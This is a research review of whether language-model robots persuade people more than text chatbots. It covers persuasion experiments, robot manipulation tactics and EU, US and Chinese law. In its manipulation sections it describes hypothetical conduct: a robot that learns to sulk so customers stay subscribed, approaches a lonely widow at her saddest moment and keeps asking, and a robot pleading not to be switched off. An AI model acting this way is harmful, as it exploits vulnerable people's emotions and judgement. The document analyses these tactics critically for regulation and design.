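*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The models' advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which rules out a large average advantage for either side. But the studies disagreed a lot (I² = 76%). In one of them, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at misleading quiz takers, though most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answers.

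The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the pooled studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, usually under 200 words, that readers could not answer. In that format, a model cannot respond to readers or use its ability to write a lot very quickly.

Newer models in longer conversations do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched people in the UK with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

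| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

When researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Without these limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Because the AI's messages became both shorter and slower, the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed. People rated the restricted AI as more humanlike, but this did not make up for the lost information.

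A further experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. However, the fundraisers had to type, and they normally speak to people in person, where saying no is more awkward. The experiment shows that an AI can get small donations without a body, but not that text works better than an appeal made in person.

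### Why people argue less with an AI

People who disagree with a speaker usually think of counterarguments, which makes them surer of their own view. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments conducted with Jung in which people did this less when they thought they were talking to an AI. All participants talked to an AI that tried to change their minds, but it told some of them it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI voiced less disagreement, gave fewer reasons for their own position and were more persuaded.

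The researchers' explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in arguing with an AI, because they think its mind is hard to change. Three further results support this. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that it could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a one-way message, which they couldn't reply to regardless of who had sent it.

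A body could strengthen or weaken this effect. If a robot in the room seems more like a person, people may think they can change its mind and start arguing with it. Arguing would make them more resistant, and the robot would lose an advantage that a text window has. But contradicting something that is looking at you may feel rude, and people would then argue even less. Nobody has tested this. In the experiment with the radar images, some people talked back to the robot coach and carried on working, so people can argue and still comply.

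Tomaino's explanation also applies more to beliefs than to requests. People who see no point in debating an AI accept its claims more easily, but they don't necessarily find it harder to refuse, since they can still close the chat window.

### From text to speech

A robot normally talks, which is slower than producing text. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words in each of roughly 6.5 replies, or about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a robot would need almost 13 minutes to say that much, leaving the person about one minute to answer. If it spoke for half of the time, it could say about 1,050 words. That is much less than the unrestricted AI wrote but about three times as much as the restricted one, so a talking robot might keep only part of the advantage.

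Speech may also carry less information per word. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones.

Language models can still change opinions by voice. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers assigned the model one of these positions or none, kept its replies short, and did not tell it to persuade anyone. People moved towards the model's assigned position, and moved more when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. They also moved towards that view when the model had no assigned position.

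The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. The lack of an association is weak evidence, because there were few conversations without this behavior to compare against. But it is consistent with the results of the survival problems, in which people liked a robot more than a voice but did not follow its advice more.

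Frantzi and colleagues had no text version for comparison. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models were more persuasive than control conversations in both text and audio. However, only 24 people used audio, and they could read a transcript as they talked. They were also a separate group from the people who used text, so the result doesn't show whether text or audio worked better. For human speakers, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study of political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

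### Robots that run on language models

The experiments that put a language model into a robot are far smaller, and they mostly measure something other than persuasion. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a persuasion test. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate a Pepper robot's words and gestures. Twelve people divided 100 Swiss francs between three charities, 20 lessons between school subjects, and 400 grams of food between types of ingredient. After each division, the robot argued for the option that had received the least, and the person could ask questions before deciding again.

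People complied in 22 of the 36 attempts (61%), but the robot usually asked for little. It suggested moving 10 of the 100 francs, one or two of the 20 lessons, and about 34 of the 400 grams. This is evidence that people complied with small requests, but their general attitudes to the topics showed no sign of change.

The pilot did not compare the robot with a chatbot, a voice or no advice, so it can't show how much the robot influenced people, or how much of that influence came from its body. Someone who had second thoughts without any advice would probably also have added to their smallest amount, since it had more room to rise than to fall. The researchers presented the study as a trial of their method, and it was useful for that purpose. They were also right to record behaviour, because one participant said the robot was not persuasive at all but had followed all three of its suggestions.

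Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, compared a robot with a chatbot, but measured participation and self-disclosure. For two weeks, 26 university students did daily cognitive behavioral therapy exercises at home, led by GPT-3.5. Fourteen used a Blossom, a small, crochet-covered robot that moved its head and spoke the model's messages aloud, and 12 used a chatbot. Trained annotators judged how actively the students took part and how often they revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions.

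| Share of students' replies | Robot: first day | Robot: last day | Chatbot: first day | Chatbot: last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively engaged | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |
| Intimate opinions, judgements or emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |

Engagement and disclosure both rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot, and the differences between these trends were statistically significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01, respectively). Students did not reveal significantly more facts about themselves to the robot. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024), an earlier paper from the project, reports that they did not talk to it significantly longer either. The robot seems to have affected the content of what students said more than the amount.

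This is nearly the opposite of the result with Pearl, where people wrote less about their bad behaviour to Pearl than to an animated agent. Time could explain the difference, since people met Pearl only once and most of the gap in the therapy study appeared after the first day. But the therapy study's groups were tiny, and its analysis compared only the first and last days. The exercises were also optional after day eight, so the last day may have differed between students.

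The robot added a voice as well as a body, so a talking phone might have kept students just as engaged. The study didn't measure whether students changed their beliefs or followed advice. A machine could use personal information that people disclose to persuade them later, but personalisation produced a small gain in the political experiments, which suggests that this wouldn't always help much.

Biswas and Murray, in *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, avoided part of this problem by giving both machines a synthetic voice. Thirty-two people talked with a Pepper robot and with a laptop that ran the same language model. They found the robot more engaging, felt more connected to it, and thought the conversation was more natural. They also rated the robot's replies as more relevant, although the same model produced them. A body may therefore improve people's opinion of what a machine says, which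 could make its words more convincing. However, everyone talked with both machines, so people could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. The study also did not measure persuasion.

A body can lower people's opinion of a language model. In Wang, Quek and colleagues' *To Embody or Not* (2026), people worked on cooperative tasks with versions of an agent with and without a body. They rated the version without a body as more competent, and many found the embodied version more sycophantic. The researchers suggest that a body, which usually makes an agent seem more credible, can make a sycophantic agent seem less credible. That would be a problem for Pepper, which complimented people in the persuasion pilot whether or not they followed its suggestions. But Wang and colleagues count a visual representation as embodiment, so their result may not apply to physical robots. Rated competence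 is also not the same as persuasion, though it may affect whether people take advice.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to the same language model in text, voice or robot form and measured how much it persuaded them. The existing evidence comes from separate studies that used different models. The robots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama model, while the strongest results for text came from much newer systems. Comparing the 61% compliance with Pepper to the 12-point shifts in the political experiments therefore can't show what a body adds, especially since the two figures measure different things.

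An early study by Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, had almost the right design. It used a version of GPT-3.5 in three forms. Participants typed to it, talked to a Pepper robot hidden behind a black screen, or talked to the same robot in full view. The two spoken versions had the same voice and speech software, so they differed only in whether people could see the robot. Each of the 32 participants did one of four tasks with all three forms, in varying order.

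One task was a negotiation in which the agent tried to sell second-hand goods for as much as possible and the participant tried to buy them cheaply. The final price would have measured influence directly, but the paper does not report it, and with eight people on that task, a comparison of prices would have had little statistical power. The paper does report satisfaction ratings, which were higher with text than with the hidden robot and marginally higher with text than with the visible one. The three forms did not differ significantly in how likeable or intelligent they seemed.

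The interviews are more informative about how a body might affect a negotiation. Four people said the robot was best at building the connection they needed to make a deal. Three were less willing to negotiate over expensive items with the text agent, and one said it seemed "too machinery and sketchy" for buying a car. These opinions don't show that anyone paid the robot more.

In another task, people made up a story with the agent, and four found the robot's presence uncomfortable. It kept looking at them while it waited, so they felt they had to answer at once. One said that typing gave them more time to think. This pressure could make a robot harder to refuse, because it leaves people less time to find a reason to say no. The pressure could also make them avoid the robot.

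Later studies cover other parts of the missing test. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes phone conversations in which AI agents, randomly assigned a male or female voice, tried to change the political views of 4,300 people. This shows that large spoken experiments are possible, though robots would cost far more than phone calls. *Embodiment matters in LLM-driven interactive storytelling*, by Nandanwar, Mishra and colleagues, compares a physical robot with a virtual agent that both use a language model, but the task is storytelling rather than persuasion.

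### What the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model predicts

Without direct evidence, theory might at least suggest what to expect. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, propose the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, which covers chatbots, animated characters and robots that run on generative AI. Older theories mostly explain how people respond to a persuasive message. This one starts with what the machine knows, because researchers can't script a language model's exact words but can control the information they give it. The model has this sequence:

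agent's knowledge → agent's persuasive behaviour → person's response

The agent can use information about itself (such as its role and personality), the user, and the situation, including the topic. This information shapes what the agent says and how it says it, for example with gestures or tone of voice. People then form attitudes towards the agent and the message, which determine whether their beliefs or behaviour change.

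The main prediction is that changing an agent's knowledge will change how persuasive it is. A first test partly supported this. In the test, 113 people talked online with a GPT-4 chat agent about how to divide resources in fitness, nutrition and investment tasks. The agent was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the task, apparently because people thought better of the agent and then of its message. Giving it an assertive, outgoing personality had no significant effect, but the test may have been too small to detect one.

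Differences between the tasks may explain why knowing the user helped, while personalisation had only a small effect in the UK political experiments. Someone's personal details are more relevant to a good fitness plan than to whether a tax policy is wise.

The model treats a robot's body as part of the context, along with factors like the difficulty of the task and the user's background. A body can therefore matter in several ways, for example by making gestures possible or changing how people see the agent. If people reveal more to a robot, as the students did to Blossom, the robot would also have more information about them to use. But the model's first test did not include a robot, and the model doesn't predict whether a robot will persuade people more than a chatbot that has the same information, so any result of the missing experiment would be compatible with it.

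### Help, hindrance or no difference

The best argument that a body would help is that people might talk to a robot more often and for longer. The text experiments paid people to sit through a conversation, but outside a study people can ignore a chatbot. The effect of a conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, and in the therapy study students became more engaged with a robot over two weeks, while interest in the chatbot declined. A household robot could therefore have more influence than a chatbot over a year, even if it is no more persuasive in any one conversation.

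This argument assumes that interest in the robot would last longer than two weeks and that the effects of repeated conversations add up, but nobody has shown either. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions changed little even after repeated exposure to a model's arguments, although some people's changed more than others'.

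A body might also make a language model's requests harder to refuse. The robots that asked people to keep renaming files or searching images had only a few prepared ways of urging them on. A language model could respond to the reason a person gives for stopping, while the robot's presence makes it awkward to leave. This combination is plausible and worrying, but the persuasion pilot with Pepper hardly tested it, because the robot made modest suggestions and people had no strong reason to refuse.

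A body probably makes little difference to how well an AI system changes opinions. Across the groups in the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive people and AI systems were. This is a correlation across only 13 groups, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but when the AI was restricted, it made fewer claims and was less persuasive. If people respond mainly to the information, they should respond similarly wherever it comes from. Consistent with this, the physical robot in the drone task had no more influence than its projected copy.

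Speech could even make the robot less persuasive than text, since listeners can't skim or reread what it says. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study complained of having to wait for Pepper to finish and then forgetting what it had said. But participants who were making drinks found it easier to talk than to stop and type, so speech may be an advantage when people are using their hands.

Technical faults add to the problem. In the persuasion pilot, Pepper paused for about three seconds before answering and misheard all or part of 39% of what people said. People didn't notice most of these errors because Pepper's replies still made sense, but several participants complained about the pauses. In Kim and colleagues' study, Pepper's movements seemed random next to its fluent speech, and one person found the mismatch creepy.

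The body helped with one of these faults. People had fewer communication failures when they could see Pepper than when it was behind the screen, partly because they could tell from a lowered arm or tilted head that it had finished speaking.

Some of these obstacles are already disappearing. After the pilot, Vonschallen and colleagues developed a new system for Pepper that replies in less than a second and lets people interrupt. The limit on how fast a robot can usefully talk will remain, but a robot with a screen could display detailed arguments while it speaks. None of these experiments has tested how persuasive that combination of detailed text and physical presence would be.

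## Manipulation by robots and the law on it

A robot that runs on a language model could combine strong arguments with a physical presence that makes people uneasy about refusing. This influence can help people, for example by persuading someone to take their medicine. The concern is manipulation, influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement.

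### When influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers have defined manipulation in three main ways: as influence that bypasses reasoning, as pressure that falls short of force, and as trickery. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, propose a version of the trickery view, in which manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and that person doesn't notice and couldn't easily find out. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, but both happen in the open. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also play on guilt or desire without planting a false belief.

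On this view, even some well-meant nudges are manipulative. (A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything.) Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative because it works without people noticing, though Susser and colleagues accept that the benefits may justify it. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they help people decide for themselves.

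This definition is awkward to apply to robots because much of what they do is easy to see. If a robot hangs its head when its owner says no, and the owner recognises this as a sales tactic, the influence is not hidden, so by this definition the manipulation has failed. Someone who defines manipulation as pressure would still object to the gesture.

The definition also requires intention. *Responsible Personalisation* includes manipulation that nobody planned, and its main test is whether the influence serves the designer's goals or the user's own considered interests. Suppose a company trains a robot to keep customers subscribed, and the robot learns that customers are less likely to cancel when it sulks. The customer is no better off than if the company had planned the sulking. The company might not notice a problem, because its data would record more use and more compliance as success.

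Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. Experiments with robots have mostly measured what people did or felt in a single session, which can't show whether the robots reduced their autonomy.

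Designers call interfaces that trick or push people "dark patterns". *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) defines a social dark pattern as the use of social signals to manipulate people's behaviour, by stirring up emotions or giving them a false idea of what the machine is. Social dark patterns work because people care about the feelings and opinions of anything that acts like a social being. Any interface can use them, with or without a physical body.

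### What a robot can do that a text window can't

A mobile robot can go to a particular person in a particular room, whereas a chatbot has to wait until someone opens it or send a notification that they can ignore. The robot at Harvard got into some residences by approaching people, but it didn't pick a moment when they would find it especially hard to say no.

The idea of targeting people at vulnerable moments comes from online advertising. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "insecure" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could. A company can therefore look for vulnerable moments without a robot. It is conjecture that the company would sell more by sending a robot over at those moments.

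Someone who has refused a chatbot can close the window, but a robot is still in the room. *Responsible Personalisation* suggests that this could make a robot's behaviour harder to overlook or disengage from. The best evidence is the radar experiment, in which people kept working longer with a coach in the room than with one on video, but that result was borderline and not specific to robots. Persistence can also backfire. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin describe a robot that detects smoke and repeatedly asks its owner not to smoke, and they expect this could anger the owner and make them avoid the robot.

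A robot with cameras and microphones can also learn things that people never type. It could combine someone's gaze, tone of voice, movements and routines to infer their health, mood or relationships. Smart-home devices raise similar concerns, but a robot can follow people between rooms and start conversations with visitors.

It is less clear that this knowledge would make a robot much more persuasive. Vonschallen and colleagues cite research in which language models had more influence when they adapted messages to people's personality or politics. They also suggest that an agent could win more trust by detecting emotion in a voice or face and responding with empathy. But personal information made little difference in the UK political experiments. Knowing that someone is lonely tonight might be more useful to a seller than knowing their age and politics, but none of these studies tested that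 with a robot.

The evidence is stronger for displays of feeling, such as the Nao robot's plea not to be switched off. Borenstein and Arkin also cite a 2012 experiment suggesting that people comply more with a robot's request when the robot shows emotion while making it.

Appearance may work in the same way. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of robots in dementia care, found that many have large eyes, rounded faces and the sounds of a baby or pet, which make people want to look after them. The review suggests that these features might be a dark pattern, because the urge to care could override someone's understanding that the robot is a machine. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that cuteness has led people with dementia to do anything against their interests.

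Characters on a screen can also look cute and plead. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) names Replika, a companion chatbot with no physical body, as a product that uses dark patterns. The experiments on sympathy suggest that a body strengthens the effect on people's feelings, but they didn't test how people would act.

Designers are getting better at choosing appealing features. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a study in which 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that put different faces and voices on Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a tail. Faces conveyed emotion and created a connection better than sounds did. Volunteers said it was important to read the robot's emotions correctly, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. The researchers wanted to make better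 companions, but a company could use the same method to identify the face that customers find hardest to refuse.

There is good evidence that people become attached to robots, though attachment takes longer to build. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot over five months at a day-care centre. Adults have become attached to robot vacuum cleaners and even remote-controlled bomb disposal robots. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. It also cites a study in which people were more willing to keep using a robot after it failed than a smart speaker after it failed, which suggests that a body can make people more forgiving.

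The roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned in 2011 that a company could use people's bonds with their robots to sell its products. This is a reasonable inference, but evidence that people love their robots doesn't show that they will buy what the robots recommend. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that some of the risks they describe for children are speculative. It would be unethical to raise babies with robots to see what happens, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as studies of neglected children in Romanian orphanages.

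### Whether displayed feelings deceive people

An older dispute is whether robots deceive people when they look sad or say they care. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that they do, even if nobody intended it. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it, although its makers designed it as a toy. Birds avoid the harmless viceroy butterfly because it looks like a kind they can't eat, although the butterfly doesn't intend to deceive them. By the same reasoning, someone who believes that a robot loves them has been deceived, whatever its designers intended.

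Sorell and Draper, whose 2017 paper the Sharkeys answer, think a robot deceives people only if someone deliberately makes them believe it is a real person or animal. In their view, Paro deceives nobody, because it can comfort people who know it isn't a seal. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compares robots to a magic show, where the audience enjoys an illusion it knows is a trick.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, but the Sharkeys' more useful argument is about harm. They judge a deception by its likely effects on people and society, not by the designer's motives. By this standard, a robot pet that calms a frightened patient may be acceptable, while one that leads a family to visit less often may not be, even if the same well-meaning company made both. The magic-show comparison also works less well for young children and people with dementia, who may not know they are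 watching a trick.

Neither side's definition of deception covers everything that matters, because people can respond to a display they don't believe. Someone may know that a robot feels nothing and still find it unpleasant to switch it off while it begs. Telling them that the robot has no feelings wouldn't correct a false belief and might not make it easier to refuse. The definition in *Computers as Bad Social Actors* does cover this case, since it includes designs that manipulate by stirring up emotion as well as those that mislead.

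People seem to dislike robots that fake feelings, but they dislike robots that hide abilities more. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) describes a study in which 498 people each read one of three stories about a robot. In one, the robot lied about the outside world. In another, it hid something it could do, and in the third, it claimed an inner state it lacked. People rated hiding an ability as the most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the other two about equally deceptive, but generally approved of the lie and disapproved of the false inner state. When the robot hid an ability, they often blamed others as well as the robot, such as its designers.

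The stories also differed in setting, from medical care to a shop, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the type of deception. People may have approved of the lie because it seemed kind. Nobody in the study met a robot, so it shows what people think of such behaviour, not whether it would work on them.

Borenstein and Arkin consider whether a robot could use the same methods for good ends. They imagine a companion robot that smiles when children share toys and looks disappointed when they don't, or that taps a busy parent on the shoulder because a child has been watching television alone for hours. In favor of such nudges, they argue that people are forgetful and distracted, and often fail to do what they themselves would want. A robot's influence is also reversible, because its owner can turn it off. Unlike with a human friend, the owner can decide in advance how the robot may influence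 them.

A robot that looks disappointed, though, shows a child a feeling it doesn't have, and children are among the people the Sharkeys most want to protect. The Sharkeys would ask what the child learns from it. A child might learn to share, or might come to prefer a companion whose moods are easy to predict. The two papers differ less than this example suggests, because Borenstein and Arkin also worry about manipulation and leave open whether such nudges are ethical.

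They describe three ways to set up a robot's nudges. With "opt in", the owner has to turn them on. With "opt out", they are on until the owner changes the setting, which would reach more people because most never change a default. With "no way out", the owner can't turn them off. Opting in best answers the objection about hidden influence, provided the owner understands what they are agreeing to. It does little for a visitor or for a child whose parent chose the settings.

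### Robots already on sale

Some products can already do several of these things. ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, starts conversations without waiting for a command, and New York State began giving it to older residents in 2022. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Remote workers can operate it when it can't do a task by itself, so a stranger may be able to see inside the home.

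Buyers may find it hard to tell what a social robot can do. In *Promises, Promises*, Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found that social robots vary widely in how they communicate their intelligent features and the benefits of those features. Customers also disagreed widely about the robots' abilities, and some were frustrated with the products.

Toys that run on language models have caused the clearest incidents. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear, discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives and matches. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily withdrew it. Some of the AI toys the group tested, which are meant for young children, also acted dismayed when users said they had to leave, a milder version of the plea in the switch-off experiment.

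Another company's closure shows how much power a manufacturer can have over owners who are attached to its robot. Embodied, which sold a $799 robot companion for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so parents had to prepare their children to lose it. A company in that position could charge families to keep a robot working because their child is attached to it, though Embodied was not trying to sell them anything.

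None of these incidents involved a robot using someone's attachment to sell them something. *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* (Dula, Rosero and Phillips, 2023) suggests ways that dark patterns could exploit emotional bonds with robots, particularly in elder care and children's education, but these are possible risks, not reported cases.

### Selling a subscription to a lonely owner

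An invented example shows how the different kinds of influence could combine. A 78-year-old widow has lived with a small mobile robot for six months, and its maker wants to sell her a €15-a-month subscription. In the honest version, the robot tells her at lunchtime what the subscription includes and costs, and drops the subject when she declines.

In the other version, the robot has learned that she is saddest on Sunday evenings, after her daughter's weekly call. It rolls up to her chair just after the call ends and tells her that it will forget their conversations without the subscription. This is true, because the company will delete them. When she says no, it lowers its head and says it will miss remembering her. It stays beside the chair and asks again the next evening.

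The timing of the robot's approach is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, because she doesn't know why it came when it did. The threat to delete the robot's memories is open and true, so pressure is a better description, although the company created the loss that it offers to prevent. The robot's sadness deceives her if she believes it is real, and may still influence her if she doesn't.

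Repetition could matter more than any of these. If she had a 3% chance of agreeing each evening, independently of the evenings before, her chance of agreeing at least once in a month would be

1 − (1 − 0.03)³⁰ ≈ 0.60

In reality the evenings wouldn't be independent. She might get annoyed and become less likely to agree, or get worn down and become more likely to. The experiments don't show which, because they rarely lasted more than one session.

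A chatbot could use most of the same tactics, such as messaging her on Sunday evening, threatening to forget her and saying it was sad. A robot can also approach her, lower its head and stay beside her chair. How much this would increase sales is unknown, because the people who spared the pleading Nao gave up nothing by doing so, while this owner would pay €180 a year.

### The EU's AI Act

European law directly bans some manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU considers an unacceptable risk. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, according to a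 summary by EPR, a European network of disability services.

For either ban to apply, the system must also materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that objective, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion need not be intended, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it didn't want the result. It could still argue that a robot that learned to sulk by itself was not "purposefully" manipulative.

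The bans apply to robots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the bans cover any AI system, including a general-purpose one built into something else. The wording of the bans does not limit manipulative techniques to verbal ones, so a robot's well-timed approach or lowered head should count. A robot's permanently large eyes are harder to bring under the bans, because they are part of its casing and not something the AI system does.

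For the widow, the main obstacle is probably the amount of harm. Her age could bring her under the ban on exploiting vulnerability, although the ban does not list loneliness. But a regulator might not consider €180 a year significant harm, even though the Act recognises that harm can build up over time. The ban would apply more clearly if the robot had persuaded her to hand over her savings. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and authorities have to assess each case, so it is hard to predict how much harm they would consider significant.

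Responsibility would lie mainly with the manufacturer. Under the guidelines, people who use an AI system at home for purely personal purposes do not have the duties of a professional user, but providers should use safe design, technical safeguards and user control to prevent foreseeable manipulation.

The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In a home it is legal but "high-risk", which means the manufacturer has to manage the risks and provide for human oversight. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or voice, so these rules would cover a robot that reads the widow's face but not a chatbot that guesses her mood from typed messages.

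Those duties don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and delayed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
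| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment left the bans on manipulation in place but narrowed the category of AI that counts as high-risk for being a safety component of a product. The category no longer includes software that only assists users or makes a product more convenient, so it would usually exclude the software behind a robot's conversation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where separate machinery law replaces the Act's technical obligations. Machinery law deals mainly with injuries and accidents, so it is unlikely to do much about a robot's sales talk.

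### Consumer law in Europe

According to the Commission's guidelines, a practice the AI Act allows may still break other laws. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the widow's case better than the AI Act. It bans aggressive selling that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice, even if it causes no significant harm. To decide whether selling is aggressive, authorities consider its timing, location and persistence, and whether the seller knowingly exploited a serious misfortune. A robot that approaches its owner when her grief is worst and asks again every evening could meet several of those criteria.

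The directive also has a list of practices that are always unfair, which was written with human sellers in mind. Salespeople may not ignore a request to leave someone's home, and companies may not keep making unwanted offers by telephone, email or other remote media. A robot kept in its owner's home isn't a visiting salesperson, and it is unclear whether it counts as a remote medium, so an authority would probably have to rely on the general test of aggressive selling.

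European consumers can usually cancel a contract made at a distance or away from business premises within 14 days. This right would help the widow if she changed her mind, but she would have to cancel with the robot still beside her.

Data protection law also applies. *Responsible Personalisation* notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and use it only for stated purposes. If the robot recorded the widow's voice to understand her commands, its maker could not simply use the recordings to work out when she is sad. However, people often consent to a microphone or camera without knowing what a company will infer from the recordings.

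### Rules in the United States and China

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve robots. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If a company targets a particular group, such as older people, the commission considers how that group would understand the practice. A robot's claim to be sad might be deceptive if owners believed it and paid because of it. If owners felt sorry for the robot without believing it, the commission would have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

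A separate federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home when a seller or a representative "personally solicits" the sale. It is uncertain whether a robot can do that, and this may be the clearest example of an American rule whose protection depends on how the law classifies a machine's physical presence.

Two states have passed laws on AI companions. New York's, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about their emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. These systems must regularly remind users that the companion is not human and must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar aims and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. Its definition excludes voice-controlled speakers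 that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

Neither definition requires a screen, so both laws seem to cover a talking robot companion. But they mainly require disclosure and crisis support. The widow already knows her robot is a machine, and reminding her would not stop it from rolling up to her on Sunday evenings.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The rules would forbid providers from making emotional dependence a design goal and require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions would also have to let people leave easily and stop when asked. For a chatbot, that means ending the conversation, but the draft does not specify whether a robot would also have to leave the room.

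## How to test a robot's influence on people

To judge whether the widow's robot manipulated her, a regulator has to find out how much its timing, lowered head and repeated requests changed what she did. Manufacturers already check whether robots crush fingers or fall on people. Finding out whether a robot can pressure someone into a purchase takes a different kind of test, which the main safety standard for service robots doesn't seem to include.

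### What current standards and tests cover

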